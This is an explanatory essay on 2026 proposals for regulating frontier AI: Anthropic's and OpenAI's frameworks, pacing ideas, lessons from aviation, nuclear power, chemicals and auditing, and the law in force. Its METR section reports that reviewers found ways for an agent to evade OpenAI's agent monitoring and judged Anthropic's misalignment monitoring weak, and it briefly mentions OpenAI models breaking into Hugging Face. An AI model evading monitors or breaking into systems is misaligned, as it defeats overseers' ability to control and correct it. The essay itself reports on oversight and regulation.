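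An agency may still depend on the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. An AI agency would also struggle to find engineers who understood a model but did not work for the company that made it. But it could at least order a company to withdraw a model while investigators worked out what had gone wrong.

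The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drafted a bill for such an agency in 2024. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes how the bill would sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Low-concern systems would face no restrictions, and medium-concern systems would need monthly checks for new abilities. High-concern systems would need a permit, and the most worrying would also need further precautions. Officials would judge each permit application as a whole, which would let them respond to unforeseen dangers but also favour companies they liked.

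### Amodei's aviation-style proposal

On 10 June 2026, Amodei proposed an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration for AI. He wanted the government to be able to block models only over the four risks he had named, with protection against political favouritism. He also warned that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, which would call for stricter rules.

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to a developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would work in four steps:

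1. The company tests its models and publishes a risk report at least every six months. The report also covers any model that is substantially riskier than the public ones and in use only inside the company.
2. An independent evaluator receives the full report, access to the company's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, then publishes a review.
3. A government agency looks for specific violations: missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
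4. If it finds a violation, the agency can seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the company puts things right. In extreme cases it can restrict models already in use.

Anthropic offered legislators several ways to limit the agency's power. One would require the agency to ask a court to impose any penalty. Another would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. This restriction would make it harder for an official to punish a company for political reasons, but it would give the evaluator great influence. If the evaluator wrongly judged a model safe, government scientists who recognized the mistake could do nothing.

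The evaluator's independence therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones to companies at random. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that emissions were just under the legal limit. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. At those factories, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, and pollution fell too.

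The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Rechecking would also be harder for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a model would deceive its developers, and honest evaluators may disagree about it.

### OpenAI's federal framework and Hassabis's international body

OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June. Khan (2026) examined it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, before public release. CAISI would develop the tests with help from the companies. Each large developer would also hire an outside auditor once a year.

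CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it. The company would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide what to do. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

If CAISI had enough staff to evaluate two models a month and five companies submitted models at once, three could be released unevaluated after a 30-day deadline. Khan suggested giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it falls behind. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, but Khan expected CAISI to have trouble hiring experts because AI companies pay them far more.

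OpenAI's plan would avoid giving a government official a veto over what a company may publish, which is a legitimate aim. But it relies on embarrassment before a release and liability after it. Khan thought this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

Khan also asked why private auditors were necessary. Governments usually use them when there are too many inspections for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government assessment and bring in private firms gradually, if a healthy market for them developed. The government would have to approve the firms and keep its own power to act.

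Whoever designs the tests may have the most lasting influence under OpenAI's plan. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would develop one partly from measurements that the companies supplied. If the companies shaped the test so that their current practices passed, even a strict law would require very little of them.

The two plans also treat state laws differently. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan warned that if Congress cancelled those rules before CAISI was ready, neither the state nor the federal system would be working. Anthropic would support replacing state rules only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. In a November passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most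 areas.

In early 2025 Demis Hassabis suggested an international research centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, for the final steps towards human-level AI. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would watch for unsafe projects, and many countries would have a say in supervising the work. Such a body could oversee Chinese developers, which no American agency can. But IAEA inspectors can only report a country that breaks its promises, not close its reactors, so a similar AI body would need governments willing to act on its reports.

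### The five principles of November 2026

Amodei's June plan dealt mainly with models that were ready for release. In November, Amodei extended it to work inside the companies, with five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or firms they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use through a defined procedure.
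3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have roughly the same access as employees, and would check that safety practices worked as the company described.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

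In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) thought that the second and fifth principles together came close to "a license to train". An agency could stop a company from training a model even when no harm was imminent. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capabilities the same day, but Parekh noted that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

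Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, found embedded evaluators the most familiar idea because bank supervisors already keep examiners on site. An ordinary evaluator might get a finished model for a few weeks, while an embedded one could read internal messages and see which test results worried the engineers and whether a manager had overruled them.

Supervisors who work inside a company can still be ignored. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the problems but failed to make the bank fix them. AI evaluators would need a quick way to take a warning to an agency that could halt the work.

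The speed limit would depend on these evaluators, because outsiders can't see which model a company uses for its own research. It would also need careful wording. If the wait applied only to a model at least 10% more capable than the last one, a company could make three improvements of 9% each and end up with a model about 30% more capable without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait, if there were a reliable way to measure capability.

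### How an agency could slow AI down

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody had explained what pacing would mean in practice. He distinguished three methods and would use all of them in sequence:

- **Input limits** reduce the resources that go into improving AI, especially computing power.
- **Safety gates** stop development until a model meets a safety standard.
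- **Speed limits** allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time.

Input limits are the easiest to measure, but Leicht thought companies could easily get round them. A company might, for example, describe research as product testing. The limits would also weaken over time. If better methods doubled the progress a company got from each chip within a year, a rule that halved its research computing would lose its effect by the end of that year.

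Amodei preferred gates to limits on computing power because a gate rewards a company for making its models safer. Lifland disagreed. The AI Futures Project thinks an agency should limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and that evidence of safety is the wrong basis for pacing AI for now. A gate works only if somebody can judge whether a safety measure is good enough, and Lifland doubts that the science allows this yet. Limiting computing power doesn't require that judgment, because an official can count chips.

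Lifland welcomed the waiting period but wanted a longer one. The group estimated that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It considers Amodei's plan much too weak without an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models.

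The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would have the government wait for evidence that automated AI research posed a severe risk before intervening. Legislators would set thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computers into new products or safety research. This approach would cost much less than an immediate pause if the danger turned out to be small. It would fail if AI progressed so fast that officials noticed a crossed threshold too late.

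David Sacks has the opposite worry, that an AI regulator would resemble the DMV. Amodei gave him some support in June by complaining that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators. An agency that took even one year to review a model would in effect ban it, because better models would have replaced it by then. Amodei thinks slow regulation is a greater danger for medicines than for AI itself, but he would still need an agency that could hire quickly and decide within weeks.

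The November proposals mostly answer Sacks's other objection, about product liability, because a company could follow every rule and still have to pay damages if its carelessness hurt someone.

Leicht gave industry supporters a reason to want a workable plan for slowing AI. If politicians become frightened of AI before anyone has designed such a plan, he expects them to choose a crude measure, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models.

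### Chemicals, nuclear power and auditing

Other industries have tried various degrees of outside control. In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared strict new laws. In 1989 the American industry association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other matters, but at first there were no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that ignored the codes.

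Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a study published in 2000. They used government pollution records from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 facilities and 1,500 companies, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not reduce pollution faster than other companies, and some results suggested they reduced it more slowly.

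In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported an even worse result from 3,278 plants. Membership in Responsible Care raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But the two economists also found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies likewise gain more from isolating dangerous tests than from slowing down.

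American nuclear operators had more success with mutual inspection. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at a plant and give it a confidential grade. The heads of all the companies hear the grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

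A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for the decline, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there were no American non-members to compare them with.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised its managers for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing report, and its top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, concluded that its influence depended on the Commission's power in the background.

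Most of the nuclear companies were also regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia. They knew, too, that another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic face a similar risk, but they compete for customers, and each could gain a great deal if the other slowed down.

Auditing allows a comparison of self-regulation and state supervision within one profession. Before 2002, the large American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review shortly after Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by offending its client.

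Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, that inspects auditors of listed companies and can fine or bar them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee, so auditors can't threaten to cut its funding. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

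Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that they had been worse on average than those that stayed. Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in America and found that those whose countries let the board inspect them were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. This is good evidence that the prospect of a government inspection improves private assessment.

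Close ties between inspectors and the industry can undermine outside supervision. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the board that inspects its audits and used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI agency would have to recruit from the frontier companies and would lose people back to them, so Khan recommended waiting periods between jobs and rules to keep staff off cases involving their former employers.

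### What METR found inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The evaluation group METR published two reviews of frontier AI companies in October 2026. In one, a METR researcher and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade this monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

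METR's other review examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. METR thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

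Both reviews found weaknesses that the public could not have seen, and OpenAI improved its monitoring. The reviews are strong evidence for giving outsiders close access, though the companies granted that access voluntarily.

The Anthropic review also exposes a gap in Anthropic's June plan, which would let the agency act if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. METR found a low risk and weak evidence, so a similar review would give the agency no reason to act, even if the next model were much more capable. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to prove that its design is safe before the FAA will approve it. To copy that part of aviation law, Congress would have to let the agency block a model whenever the company's evidence was inadequate.

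### What the law allowed in December 2026

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to get official approval before releasing an AI model. But the US government blocked two models in June 2026, using a power Congress created to regulate exports.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can officials delay or reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
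| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Officials have been able to enforce its duties for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Not through advance approval, but they can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |
| US export controls | Government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June 2026 but kept the underlying power | Yes |
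| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No |

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, publish a report by the time they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If a company released a model that it should have held back under its own framework, the state could sue for up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its August revenue rate.

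New York's law will be similar, with a new state office to oversee it and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that legislators in both states had also removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills. Illinois kept them in the law it passed in 2026. Massachusetts is still debating the subject, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports a split between Anthropic and other AI companies there.

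The EU AI Act covers more models, since its strictest duties generally begin at 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can evaluate it and demand that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which could be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic.

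European officials might still learn too little about internal models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the reporting duty depends on the definition of a "serious incident". The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so it is unclear how much of that incident OpenAI would have had to report.

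A June executive order invited AI companies to give the US government early access to their models but did not require it. On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirmed that the accord created no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, which could turn it into supervised self-regulation.

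The government had already shown it could act much more forcefully. On 12 June, two days after Amodei proposed an FAA for AI, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

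The restrictions lasted 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Secretary, when announcing the end of the restrictions, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He was describing release approval, although Congress had never passed a law to create it.

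The government acted within days, without having to prove its case in public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that officials had not published the order, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified it. In November, Amodei asked for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His proposals would give the government more power over AI companies than it has now, but would also require it to explain how it used that power.

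Export law is a poor substitute for such a procedure because it concerns who gets access to a model, not whether the model is safe. The June letter kept foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, but it probably would not have stopped Anthropic's American employees from using them to build successor models.
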